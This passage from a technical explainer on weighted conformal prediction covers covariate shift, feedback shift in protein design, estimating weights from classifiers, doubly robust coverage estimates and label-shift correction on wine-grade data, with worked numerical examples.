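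The jackknife+ doesn't hold back labelled points for calibration. Instead, it fits the model n times, each time leaving out one point and recording the absolute error on that point. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) found that the jackknife+ also loses coverage on the airfoil data under covariate shift, and they added the same weights to it. For each left-out point i, their method uses the model fitted without i to predict the new input's label, then adds and subtracts that model's error on i. The upper end of the interval is the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of the sums, and the lower end is the weighted α-quantile of the differences. The guaranteed coverage is only 1 − 2α, or 80% for α = 10%, the same as for the unweighted jackknife+ on exchangeable data.

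They also reverse the question by letting the user fix a tolerance and estimating how often predictions stay within it. Their example is a cancer drug or radiation dose that must be within about 10% of the best dose, where an interval wider than the tolerance would not help the doctor. For the nine delivery trips, calibration points with errors of at most 8 minutes hold a share of 66.7%, which is a cautious estimate of the chance that the prediction for a new long trip is off by no more than 8 minutes.

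### Weighted exchangeability

Covariate shift is one case of a broader condition that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Data points are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g takes the same value for every order of the points. If all the weight functions are constant, this is ordinary exchangeability. For covariate shift, the first n weight functions equal 1 and the last is the likelihood ratio w(x).

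The condition also covers independent points that each come from a different distribution, as long as the first distribution can produce any point that the others can. A weight function may depend on the answer as well as the input, so the condition covers label shift too. The points may also depend on each other through g, provided that g does not depend on their order.

Coverage holds in all these cases, but computing the shares can be hard. When several calibration points have their own weight functions, the share of zᵢ is a sum over all orderings that put zᵢ last, divided by a sum over all orderings. Nine calibration points plus the new point have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The ratio reduces to the simple formula when all the calibration points have the same distribution and only the new point differs.

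The likelihood ratio is sometimes easy to find because a single variable accounts for the whole shift. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital A that has labelled patient data and a hospital B that wants prediction intervals for its own patients. For privacy, hospital B shares each patient's data except sex, for which it gives only the overall share of women. If the other characteristics have the same distribution among women in both hospitals, and likewise among men, the likelihood ratio depends only on sex. With 50% women in hospital A and 80% in hospital B, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for women and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for men. Hospital A does not know the sex of each new patient, but it can safely use 1.6 for all of them because a larger weight on the new point cannot lower the threshold.

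A user can also weight the calibration data when nothing has shifted, to get better coverage for the cases they care about. A delivery company that cares about five-mile trips can weight each calibration trip by how close its distance is to five miles. This guarantees the target coverage on average over trips near that distance. The company has to recompute the intervals for every distance it cares about, and a narrower range of distances reduces the effective sample size.

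### Proteins designed by the model that predicts them

Experimenters know the distribution of test inputs when they choose it themselves. A protein engineer, for example, measures the brightness of some fluorescent proteins, fits a model and uses it to propose brighter ones. Testing a proposal in the laboratory is expensive, so the engineer wants to know how far to trust the model's prediction.

The proposals depend on the measurements, which violates an assumption behind the simple weights. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. The data arise in three steps:

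1. The engineer draws labelled points independently from one distribution.
2. These points determine a new distribution of inputs, usually through a model fitted to them.
3. The engineer draws the test input from the new distribution, and its answer follows the same distribution given the input as before.

The third step is unusually plausible for proteins, since a sequence's brightness does not depend on why someone chose to make it. But the definition of weighted exchangeability no longer applies, because the density of the test input depends on all the earlier points as well as the test point.

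An engineer with plenty of data can easily avoid this problem by using one part of the data to determine the model and the designs, and a separate part only for calibration. The design distribution then does not depend on the calibration points, so this is an ordinary covariate shift and the weighted threshold from above applies unchanged.

With only a hundred or so measurements, the engineer may want to use all of them for both purposes. Fannjiang and colleagues show how to change the weights in that case. Return to the puzzle in which someone hides which of the n + 1 points is the new one. If calibration point i had been the designed one, the engineer would have fitted the model to the other n points and obtained a different design distribution. So for each candidate answer y at the new input x, the weight of calibration point i is

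the probability of Xᵢ under the design distribution that results from the other calibration points plus (x, y) ÷ the probability of Xᵢ under the calibration distribution.

With these weights, the line of the proof in bold holds again. The prediction set contains every y whose score is at most the weighted quantile, and its coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size.

For example, suppose an engineer selects proteins with probability proportional to exp(4 × predicted brightness). For one bright calibration protein, a model trained on it predicts 1.4 and a model trained without it predicts 1.0. The unnormalised selection probabilities are then e^5.6 ≈ 270 and e^4 ≈ 55. Weights that ignore the feedback use 270, and the corrected weights use 55.

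Both parts of the likelihood ratio are often known in protein design. The engineer specifies the design distribution, or can estimate it by simulating the design procedure as many times as necessary. The original proteins often come from a known random process, such as random substitutions in a natural protein.

The method is computationally demanding because in principle it requires fitting n + 1 new models for every candidate answer. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients, each prediction is a linear function of the candidate answer, so n + 1 fits are enough for all candidates. With 96 proteins and a grid of 111 candidate answers, that means 97 fits instead of 10,767.

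Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. An earlier laboratory study had measured the red and blue brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so the brightness of any design in this set is already known. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they sampled 96, 192 or 384 proteins, fitted a ridge regression and drew one design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). With λ = 0 there is no shift. With λ = 6, a protein whose predicted brightness is 0.5 higher is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be chosen.

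For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals were wider at larger λ and narrower with more data. With 96 proteins and λ of 4 or more, or 192 proteins and λ = 6, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data set.

Weights that ignore the feedback have no guarantee here, but in these experiments they tended to give too much coverage. The difference was largest with few data points and large λ, when a single protein can noticeably change the design distribution. These weights need less computation, so an engineer with a stable model might accept them as an approximation.

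The intervals also help to choose λ. The engineer wants designs whose whole interval lies above the brightness of an existing parent protein. For blue, the share of such designs continued to rise up to λ = 6. For red, it fell once λ exceeded 2, because uncertainty grew faster than predicted brightness. Choosing λ by predicted brightness alone would have led to the largest value for both colours, since predicted brightness kept rising with λ.

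A second experiment used data splitting on a much larger data set of over 8.5 million variants of a viral shell protein used in gene therapy. Fannjiang and colleagues held out a million variants and trained a neural network on the rest to predict how well the shell packages its genetic payload. They then used the network to design new distributions of variants. They calibrated on 10,000 of the held-out variants and drew the designs from the other 990,000. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7 because they used a randomised version of the method, which removes the excess coverage.

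Even so, more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite at λ = 7, compared with almost none up to λ = 4. The 10,000 calibration weights average 1, so by the one-ninth rule a design risks an infinite set once it is about 1,100 times as likely under the design distribution as under the original one. Infinite sets always contain the answer, so they raise average coverage. If overall coverage is 90% and 17% of the sets are infinite, the finite sets contain the answer only 88% of the time (73/83). Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise.

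### Several rounds of design

Engineers usually run more than one round of design. After each round, they measure the new proteins, add them to the data and refit the model. By the third round, the data contain points from several distributions, each of which depends on all the earlier points. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the weights to this case in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*.

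Their starting point is that the hidden-point argument never needed exchangeability. For any joint density f, the probability that zᵢ is the new point is

the sum of f over all orderings that put zᵢ last ÷ the sum of f over all orderings.

Conformal prediction with these shares has coverage of at least 1 − α for any f. The user has to know f, so the impossibility results in the first section do not apply. But someone who knew f completely could compute the distribution of the new answer and would not need conformal prediction. The guarantee also holds trivially if the new input could not have occurred at any earlier point in the sequence, because its share is then 1 and the set contains every answer.

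The formula becomes useful when the unknown parts of f cancel. In repeated design, f multiplies the probability of choosing each input, given the earlier data, by the probability of each answer, given its input. The product of the answer probabilities is the same in every order of the data, so it cancels. The selection probabilities come from the engineer's own rule, which is known.

Computation is still a problem. With 32 initial proteins, the exact shares in the fifth round involve 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or about 52 million, terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds. With two rounds, the weight of point i is proportional to

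p(xᵢ | all other points) × the sum over j ≠ i of p(xⱼ | all points except i and j).

The first factor is the chance that the latest selection rule would have picked xᵢ. The sum adds up the chances that the previous round's rule would have picked each of the remaining points. This leaves 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms in the fifth round, but makes the coverage guarantee only approximate.

The approximation worked in simulations with the same fluorescent proteins. Prinster and colleagues started with 32 proteins, ran five rounds of design with ridge regression and λ = 8, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The two-round weights kept coverage above the target in every round for both colours, whereas coverage with Fannjiang and colleagues' one-round weights fell below the target in rounds two to four. With a neural network and ten rounds, weights based on three or four rounds also kept coverage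 at the target, but some intervals were infinite.

The airfoil data reappear in their tests of active learning, which repeatedly labels the inputs where the model is most uncertain. On the airfoil data and three other data sets, three-round weights kept coverage at the target level over 70 queries. Ordinary conformal prediction, one-round weights and an adaptive online method all lost coverage.

An experimenter who controls the shift can also limit it. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 150 and the highest-weighted candidate under the selection rule has a weight of 30. That candidate's share of the total weight would be 30/180 = 17%, so at a 90% target its prediction set would be infinite. If the experimenter caps all weights just below 150/9 = 16.7, and no calibration point's weight exceeds the cap, every candidate's share stays below 10% and every set is finite.

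Prinster and colleagues added such a cap to their active-learning experiments and recomputed it before each query. The cap eliminated the infinite intervals on all four data sets without reducing coverage below the target. Prediction error sometimes fell more slowly at first, because the cap kept the model closer to familiar inputs until it had collected more data, but the final error was about the same on most of the data sets.

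## Estimating the weights from data, and how the estimates fail

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the weights in the airfoil experiment because they had created the shift themselves, and protein engineers know theirs because they choose the designs. Most users don't control the shift. A hospital that calibrates on another hospital's patients can see that its own are older or sicker, but it doesn't know exactly how much more common each kind of patient is. It has to estimate the likelihood ratio from the calibration inputs and a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

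The guarantee from the previous section and the one that Prinster and colleagues prove for their weighted jackknife+ both assume that the true weights are known. Estimated weights can work very well or be useless, depending mainly on how much the two samples differ.

### From a classifier to weights

Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate the likelihood ratio:

1. Pool the two samples, and label each calibration input C = 0 and each test input C = 1.
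2. Train the classifier to predict C. Its output p̂(x) is the estimated probability that an input x came from the test sample.
3. Use the odds as the weight: ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

This works because of Bayes' rule, which gives

P(C = 1 | x) / P(C = 0 | x) = [P(C = 1) / P(C = 0)] × w(x).

The factor in square brackets depends only on the sizes of the two samples, so it is the same for every input and cancels when the method divides each weight by the total.

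Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 calibration trips, of which 100 are long, and 200 new orders, of which 100 are long. When the two sets are pooled, half of the 200 long trips are new, so the odds that a long trip is new are 1. Of the 1,000 short trips, 100 are new, so the odds for a short trip are 100/900 = 0.11. Long trips therefore get nine times the weight of short ones, which matches the ratio of the true weights, 5 and 0.56.

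Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights on the airfoil data with two classifiers, logistic regression and random forests (averages over many randomised decision trees). Average coverage was 91.0% with each, compared with 90.8% with the true weights and 82.2% without weights. Coverage varied only slightly more from trial to trial than with the true weights.

The random forests gave about 2% of inputs a probability of exactly 1 of being in the test sample, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps the weights between 1/99 and 99. The intervals were still more variable than with logistic regression, and sometimes much longer. When there was no shift, weights from logistic regression gave almost the same results as no weights, while weights from the forests made coverage slightly more variable. A flexible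 classifier can pick up chance differences between two samples.

This experiment is an easy test because it has only five inputs and the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio is a linear function of them, as logistic regression assumes. Tibshirani and colleagues note that estimating a ratio of two high-dimensional densities would be difficult.

### How much coverage wrong weights can cost

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved a limit on the damage. First rescale the estimated weights so that they average 1 over the calibration distribution, as the true weights do. Then

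coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is also over the calibration distribution. The proof is short:

1. The estimated weights define a test distribution of their own, in which each input x is ŵ(x) times as common as under the calibration distribution. Call it Q̂.
2. If the new points came from Q̂, the estimated weights would be the true ones, and coverage would be at least 1 − α.
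3. The new points actually come from Q. Under covariate shift, Q and Q̂ differ only in their inputs, and the total variation distance between them is half the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)|.
4. So coverage can't differ between Q and Q̂ by more than this distance.

The result holds for any model and any distribution of answers, but the user has to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues trained their classifiers on the calibration inputs, so the bound does not strictly apply to their experiment.

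Suppose the delivery company believes that 40% of new orders are long, but 50% are. Its weights are 4 for long trips and 0.67 for short ones, instead of 5 and 0.56. Half the average error is ½ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11) = 0.10, so coverage is at least 80%.

The actual loss would usually be much smaller. Suppose the company's threshold covers 98% of short trips and 78% of long ones. With the mix it believes in, coverage is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 78% = 90%. With the true mix, it is 88%. Misjudging a tenth of the orders lowers coverage by only a tenth of the 20-point gap between short and long trips. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the threshold covers all trips of one kind and none of the other.

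If the company doesn't use weights, ŵ is 1 everywhere and the bound becomes the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 0.4 here. Estimated weights therefore improve the guarantee only when they are closer to the true weights, on average, than a constant weight of 1, and they may not be when the shift is small and the estimate is noisy.

Clipping the weights prevents some infinite intervals but can reduce coverage. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 0.01% of the calibration distribution and 5% of the test distribution, so its true weight is 500. If the user caps the weight at 99, these inputs count for about 1% of the test distribution instead of 5%, and by the bound, coverage can fall by up to 4 points.

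Lei and Candès also give a useful upper limit on the coverage of the weighted method, which the previous section lacked. They assume that no scores tie and that the r-th moment of the weights (the average of wʳ) is bounded for some r greater than 1. With the true weights, coverage exceeds the target by at most a constant times n^(1/r − 1). This bound on the excess shrinks like 1/n for bounded weights, as in the ordinary method, and like 1/√n if only the second moment is bounded. Estimating the weights raises the upper limit on coverage by their average error and reduces the lower limit by the same amount.

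Nobody can compute the bound in practice because it depends on the true weights. It is more useful for judging which weight estimates are likely to be good enough.

### Small shifts add up across many inputs

Suppose each input has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, independently of the others, and its mean rises by 0.3 under the test distribution. On a pair of histograms for a single input, this shift would be easy to miss. With d inputs, the likelihood ratio is

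w(x) = exp(0.3 × (x₁ + … + x_d) − 0.045d).

Under the calibration distribution, w has mean 1 and w² has mean exp(0.09d), so in large samples the effective sample size is about exp(−0.09d) times the actual one. The table shows the consequences for 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target. The last column is a rough guide, calculated by applying the Beta formula from the first section to the effective sample size.

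| Number of inputs | Best possible accuracy in telling the samples apart | Effective fraction | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 91% | 914 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 63% | 64% | 638 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 68% | 41% | 407 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 75% | 17% | 165 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 86% | 1% | 11 | 8.3 points |

By the one-ninth rule from the previous section, about one new point in eight would also get an infinite interval with 50 inputs.

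All of this assumes that the user knows the weights exactly. Estimating them adds further error, which also grows with the number of inputs. Even when logistic regression is the right model, it estimates each coefficient with a standard error of at least 0.044 from 1,000 points in each sample. These errors add up over the inputs, so a typical weight is off by about 10% with five inputs and by at least 37% with 50.

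Estimation error and extreme weights are separate problems, and only estimation error goes away with more unlabelled data. Extreme weights come from the two distributions themselves, and the remedy is more labelled calibration points similar to the new ones. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, show the effect of extreme weights on the viral shell proteins from the previous section. The design procedure supplies the weights there, so they don't have to be estimated. Weighting restored coverage to about 90% or slightly above. But at the strongest shift, λ = 7, the effective sample size fell sharply, and for two of the three methods the weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate overall than the unweighted ones.

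Having many inputs is harmless if the shift is mild. In simulations with 100 inputs and 1,000 data points, Lei and Candès obtained coverage almost exactly at their 95% target with weights estimated by gradient boosting. They wanted intervals for each person's outcome under a treatment, but observed that outcome only for the people who received it. The shift was mild because the chance of treatment, which depended on only one input, was always between 25% and 50%. The true weights are proportional to one over this chance, so they differed by at most a factor of two, and the effective fraction could not fall below 89%.

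### Missing overlap and hidden changes

If the company has never calibrated on trips over ten miles and now receives orders for them, the likelihood ratio for those orders is infinite. Lei and Candès point out that using the true weights is still safe here, because an infinite weight gives an infinite interval.

Estimated weights may be finite for trips over ten miles, even though the calibration distribution has none. Logistic regression extrapolates and gives a twelve-mile trip a finite weight, as does a random forest with clipped probabilities. Suppose 20% of new orders are over ten miles, and the relative weights are perfect for all shorter trips. If the finite intervals for the trips over ten miles miss every time, coverage is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. This is lower than the 80% you would expect from the bound, because the bound averages the errors over the calibration distribution, where such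 trips never occur. In their proof, Lei and Candès give these trips infinite intervals, which requires the estimated weights to be infinite too.

A probability of exactly 1 can therefore be a useful warning that a true weight is infinite. In the airfoil experiment the true weights were all finite, so this was a false alarm and clipping was reasonable. With real data it is hard to tell whether the true weights are finite.

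A classifier can often separate the calibration data from the new data almost perfectly when they include dates, serial numbers or anything else that changes over time. Weights from the classifier that separated Lee's old and new supply-chain orders would be close to zero for nearly all the calibration orders and very large for nearly all the new ones, so most prediction sets would contain every class.

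Leaving the problematic feature out of the classifier is safe if, among points with the same values of the remaining features, the scores have the same distribution before and after the shift. A date stamp that the model ignores would meet this condition. But in two of Lee's tasks, the models relied on the sales document number more than on any other feature, so the scores depend on it, and weights estimated without it could be badly wrong.

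The covariate-shift assumption can also fail, and then even perfect weights don't help. Yang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to missing at random, a standard assumption in the study of missing data. Here the missing data are the answers for the test inputs, and the assumption is that, among points with the same inputs, whether the answer is missing is independent of the score.

Yang and colleagues mention health records, where labelling is often expensive and only some patients have labels. If staff choose which patients to label by age and diagnosis, and both are in the record, the assumption holds. But if they choose patients who look unwell and nobody records this, labelled patients may have quite different outcomes from unlabelled patients with identical records.

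Unlabelled data can't reveal such a hidden difference, but a small number of labels would help. If true coverage is 90%, the coverage observed on 200 labelled test points has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a fall to 80% would be easy to notice. Yang and colleagues also sketch an extension in which the user specifies how strong a hidden shift might be.

### Combining the weights with a model of the scores

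There are two ways to estimate the coverage a threshold t would give under the test distribution. One is to weight the calibration points and compute the share of the total weight that belongs to points with scores of at most t. The other is to fit a model m(t, x) of the probability that a point with input x has a score of at most t, then average it over the unlabelled test inputs.

Yang and colleagues combine the two. Their estimate of coverage at threshold t is

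the average of m(t, X) over the test inputs + the average of ŵ(X) × [1 if S ≤ t, otherwise 0, minus m(t, X)] over the calibration points.

The first term uses the model, and the second uses the weighted calibration data to correct the model's errors. The method picks the smallest t for which the sum is at least 1 − α. To avoid overfitting, the user estimates the weights and the model on one part of the data and chooses t on another.

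In the earlier example, the threshold covers 98% of short trips and 78% of long ones, and half of the new orders are long, so the true coverage is 88%. If the company's model is slightly off and puts coverage at 96% for short trips and 82% for long ones, the model alone would give an estimate of 89%. Weights of 4 for long trips and 0.67 for short ones, which assume that 40% of new orders are long, would alone give 90%. The table shows the combined estimates.

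| | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong weights | 88% | 88.6% |

The estimate is correct if either part is correct, which is why statisticians call such methods doubly robust. When both are wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers. Here the share of long trips implied by the weights is off by 0.10, and the model's errors differ by 0.06 between short and long trips, so the estimate is off by 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006.

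Yang and colleagues prove the general version, which bounds the error in coverage by the root mean square error of the estimated odds times that of the model, divided by the fraction of test inputs in the pooled sample. If both errors are 0.1 and half of the pooled inputs are test inputs, coverage is off by at most 0.1 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, not counting sampling error in the threshold.

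The guarantee requires large samples, overlap, and the covariate-shift assumption. The method uses one threshold for all new points, which is much faster than recomputing a weighted quantile for each, but a new point unlike anything in the calibration data no longer gets an infinite interval as a warning.

Yang and colleagues' guarantee is about coverage averaged over data sets, and it requires only one of the two estimates to converge to the truth. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* uses a closely related correction to reach the target coverage with high probability for the particular data set at hand. Yang and colleagues explain that this goal is more demanding because the product of the two estimates' errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n.

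Lei and Candès get similar protection from their choice of score. They fit a model of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answer at each input (for a 90% target) and define the score as the distance by which the answer falls outside that range, or a negative number if it falls inside. If the percentiles are accurate, 90% of the scores are at most 0 at every input. The weighted threshold is then close to 0 whatever the weights, so errors in the weights do little harm. If the percentiles are poor but the weights are accurate, the weights restore coverage.

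Yang and colleagues point out that the remaining error in this approach is about as large as the smaller of the two errors, not their product, and that the argument depends on this particular score. Still, the approach is an easy improvement for anyone already using weighted conformal prediction, because it only requires changing the score. A score that behaves the same way at every input is also useful when there is no shift.

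### Replacing many inputs with a few groups

When a single variable accounts for the whole shift, as sex did for the two hospitals in the previous section, the other inputs drop out of the likelihood ratio. This helps most when there are many of them. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from genetic measurements when the mix of ancestries has changed. Suppose that people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genes in both populations. The likelihood ratio for ancestry and genes together is then

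[Q(ancestry) × P(genes | ancestry)] / [P(ancestry) × P(genes | ancestry)] = Q(ancestry) / P(ancestry).

The genes cancel, and a problem with thousands of inputs becomes one of counting how many people belong to each ancestry.

The earlier bound shows how much easier this is. Suppose the user knows the shares of K groups in the calibration distribution, perhaps because someone fixed them when collecting the data, and estimates the shares in the test distribution from m unlabelled inputs. The error term then averages at most ½ × √((K − 1)/m), however many other features the inputs have. With five groups, the average loss of coverage is at most 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs and 1 point for 10,000. The actual loss would normally be smaller, as in the delivery example.

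The groups have to capture the whole shift, though. If the company divides its trips into short and long, and the long ones are also getting longer, the weights miss part of the change. Finer groups would capture more of it, but their weights are harder to estimate. With 50 groups and 1,000 test inputs, the limit on the average loss is 11 points.

Weighting by group can still produce extreme weights. If a group has 1% of the calibration points and 50% of the test points, the effective sample size is small even when the user knows both shares exactly.

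### Thresholds that need no likelihood ratio

Another option is to choose a family of possible shifts and find a threshold that works for all of them. As the first section mentioned, this is the approach of *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. The threshold is no longer a single number but a function of the input,

q(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_kφ_k(x),

where the user chooses the functions φ₁ to φ_k and the calibration scores determine the coefficients.

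The coefficients come from quantile regression, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. At the best coefficients, a small change in any one of them makes no difference to the total charge. For each function φⱼ, this means that

the sum over calibration points of φⱼ(Xᵢ) × [1 if Sᵢ ≤ q(Xᵢ), otherwise 0, minus (1 − α)] = 0,

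apart from a small error for points that lie exactly on the threshold. In other words, coverage weighted by φⱼ is on target. The same is then true for any weights that are a combination of the functions, so coverage holds for every shift whose likelihood ratio has this form. To make this exact for a new point, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès include the point in the regression with a trial score.

For the delivery company, φ₁ could be 1 for short trips and 0 for long ones, and φ₂ the reverse. Each kind of trip then gets its own threshold and 90% coverage. The company doesn't need to know how common long trips will be or have any unlabelled test inputs.

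A larger family of functions protects against more shifts but requires more calibration data. A fit with k functions passes exactly through about k of the n calibration scores, so coverage can exceed the target by roughly k/n. With 51 functions (a constant and 50 inputs) and 1,000 calibration scores, the excess can be up to about 5 percentage points.

Even this family would not include the shift in the table above. The likelihood ratio for that shift is an exponential function of the inputs, which a linear function approximates well only when the exponent is small. With 50 inputs, the exponent has a standard deviation of 2.1, so it is typically far too large. The user no longer has to estimate the ratio directly, but must instead choose a family that contains it.

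### Allowing for uncertainty in the weights

Jonkers and Ziegel replace each estimated weight with a range, from lᵢ to uᵢ, and look for the widest prediction interval that weights in these ranges could produce. Their method outputs a band of possible probability distributions for the answer, but the idea is easiest to see with a single threshold.

For a threshold t, the smallest share of weight that the calibration scores up to t could have is

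the sum of lᵢ over scores up to t ÷ (the sum of lᵢ over scores up to t + the sum of uᵢ over scores above t + the upper limit for the new point).

This gives the smallest plausible weight to every score the threshold covers and the largest to everything else. The cautious threshold is the smallest t at which the covered scores' share of the total weight reaches 1 − α.

In the example with nine delivery trips, short trips had a weight of 1, and long trips, including the new one, had a weight of 3. Suppose each weight could be 20% too high or too low, so that the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 for short trips and 2.4 and 3.6 for long ones. With the lower limits for the nine trips and the upper limit for the new one, the share at the largest score, 9 minutes, is (6 × 0.8 + 3 × 2.4) / (12 + 3.6) = 77%, compared with 83% before. This is below a target of 80%, so the threshold at that target goes from 9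 minutes to infinity.

The calculation is more cautious than necessary because it lets each trip's weight vary independently, even though all long trips must have the same weight. With more calibration points, the new point would matter less, so the cautious threshold would usually be finite.

If the ranges contain all the true weights at once with probability 95%, and the threshold is set for 90% coverage, actual coverage is at least 85%, since the chance that either fails is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The user can raise both levels to compensate, but this widens the intervals.

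Jonkers and Ziegel tested this in a simulation with five inputs, 1,000 points from the calibration distribution and 500 from the test distribution, repeated 100 times. They fitted a linear regression to half of the 1,000 points and used the other half for calibration. The table gives the average coverage of 90% intervals from three methods. The first uses the regression's errors, the second divides the calibration points into ten clusters, and the third assumes that larger predictions go with larger outcomes.

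| Method | No weights | True weights | Estimated weights | Ranges around the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression errors | 83.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Clusters | 87.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Ordered predictions | 86.0% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

On average, estimating the weights did not reduce coverage here, and the ranges only made the intervals more conservative. Results on individual data sets give a stronger reason to use the ranges. With regression errors, a tenth of the runs had coverage below 86.6% using the estimated weights and below 92.8% using the ranges.

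However, most of that variation was not due to errors in the weights, because a tenth of the runs still fell below 86.4% with the true weights. The ranges seem to have helped mainly by widening all the intervals, and a user could get much the same effect by asking for 95% coverage.

The shift in the simulation was also fairly mild. The probability that a point belonged to the test distribution was always between 10% and 90%, so the odds stayed between 1/9 and 9. Ranges for the weights should matter more when the weights are harder to estimate, but the ranges are then also harder to get right. Jonkers and Ziegel derive their ranges from a fitted model of which sample a point belongs to, and the ranges are valid only in large samples. If the form of that model is wrong, more data will make the ranges narrower without bringing them closer to the true weights.

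## Wine grades: correcting a change in class frequencies

Weights based on the inputs are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. If only the class frequencies have changed, the user needs one weight per class, however many inputs there are. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) extended weighted conformal prediction to this case in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*.

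Label shift is most plausible when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a data set of 4,898 white wines, using a neural network to predict a wine's grade from 11 features. They kept only grades 5, 6 and 7, which cover over 90% of the wines, and resampled the data to create a shift.

| Grade | Frequency, calibration distribution | Frequency, test distribution | Weight |
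|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 0.4/0.1 = 4 |
| 6 | 40% | 50% | 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 |
| 7 | 50% | 10% | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 |

The label shift assumption holds here because the resampling changed only how often each grade occurs. In real life it would be doubtful for wine, because a wine's chemistry affects its grade and not the other way round.

### One threshold for each candidate grade

The likelihood ratio of a wine with measurements x and grade y is

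[Q(y) × P(x | y)] / [P(y) × P(x | y)] = Q(y) / P(y).

The measurements cancel, which leaves the weights in the table. The data are weighted exchangeable, so the coverage proof from the airfoil section applies.

However, the weighted threshold also depends on the weight of the new point, and nobody knows the new wine's grade. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this by trying each grade in turn:

1. Suppose the new wine has grade y, and give it the weight of that grade.
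2. Compute the weighted threshold.
3. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at most this threshold.

The set covers the new wine if the wine's true grade passes this test. The supposed weight is correct for the true grade, so the wrong weights for the other grades don't affect coverage.

The experiment had about 100 calibration wines, so we can expect 10 of grade 5, 40 of grade 6 and 50 of grade 7. Their weights add up to 10 × 4 + 40 × 1.25 + 50 × 0.2 = 100. Suppose the four highest scores are 0.95 and 0.96, from wines of grade 6, and 0.97 and 0.99, from wines of grade 5. The running totals of weight at these scores are 90.75, 92, 96 and 100.

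| Candidate grade | Total weight with the new wine | 90% of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 101.25 | 91.1 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 100.2 | 90.2 | 0.95 |

The thresholds differ only because a single grade 5 wine has a noticeable share of the total weight. With thousands of calibration wines, the thresholds would be almost the same.

The weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 to 100²/(10 × 4² + 40 × 1.25² + 50 × 0.2²), or about 45. This raises the standard deviation of coverage, calculated with the Beta formula, from 3.0 to about 4.4 percentage points.

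The score is the adaptive score from the supply-chain study, except that it includes only a random fraction of the grade's own probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest adding the most probable class to any empty set when making predictions, but not when calibrating.

### What the correction achieved

Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated the experiment over many random splits and plotted the coverages without giving percentages. Without a correction, median coverage was significantly below the 90% target. With the true weights, it closely matched the target, and with estimated weights the match was slightly worse. A simulation with three overlapping classes also needed a correction, and both true and estimated weights brought coverage back to the target.

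As with the short and long trips, the coverage lost without a correction depends on how unevenly the ordinary threshold covers the classes. If it covers 70% of grade 5 wines, 90% of grade 6 and 94% of grade 7, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.4 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% + 0.1 × 94% ≈ 82%.

Label shift barely changes coverage if the threshold covers all classes about equally. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) simulated label shift with 10 and 60 classes, and ordinary conformal prediction still had coverage of 88.7% to 89.9%.

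The wrong correction can be worse than none. In the same simulation, Han and colleagues also tried weights based on the inputs, as if this were a covariate shift. Coverage of the worst class was 80% to 87% with these weights, compared with 88% to 89% for the ordinary threshold.

### Black-box shift estimation

A user who has only unlabelled new data doesn't know the new class frequencies. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated them with black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018. This method counts the classifier's predictions on the new data and corrects the counts for the classifier's known error rates.

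1. Take labelled points from the calibration distribution that the classifier did not train on. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of them that have true class j and predicted class i. This table is the confusion matrix.
2. Run the classifier on the unlabelled test inputs, and let μᵢ be the share that it assigns to class i.
3. Solve the equations μᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ w(j) for the weights w.

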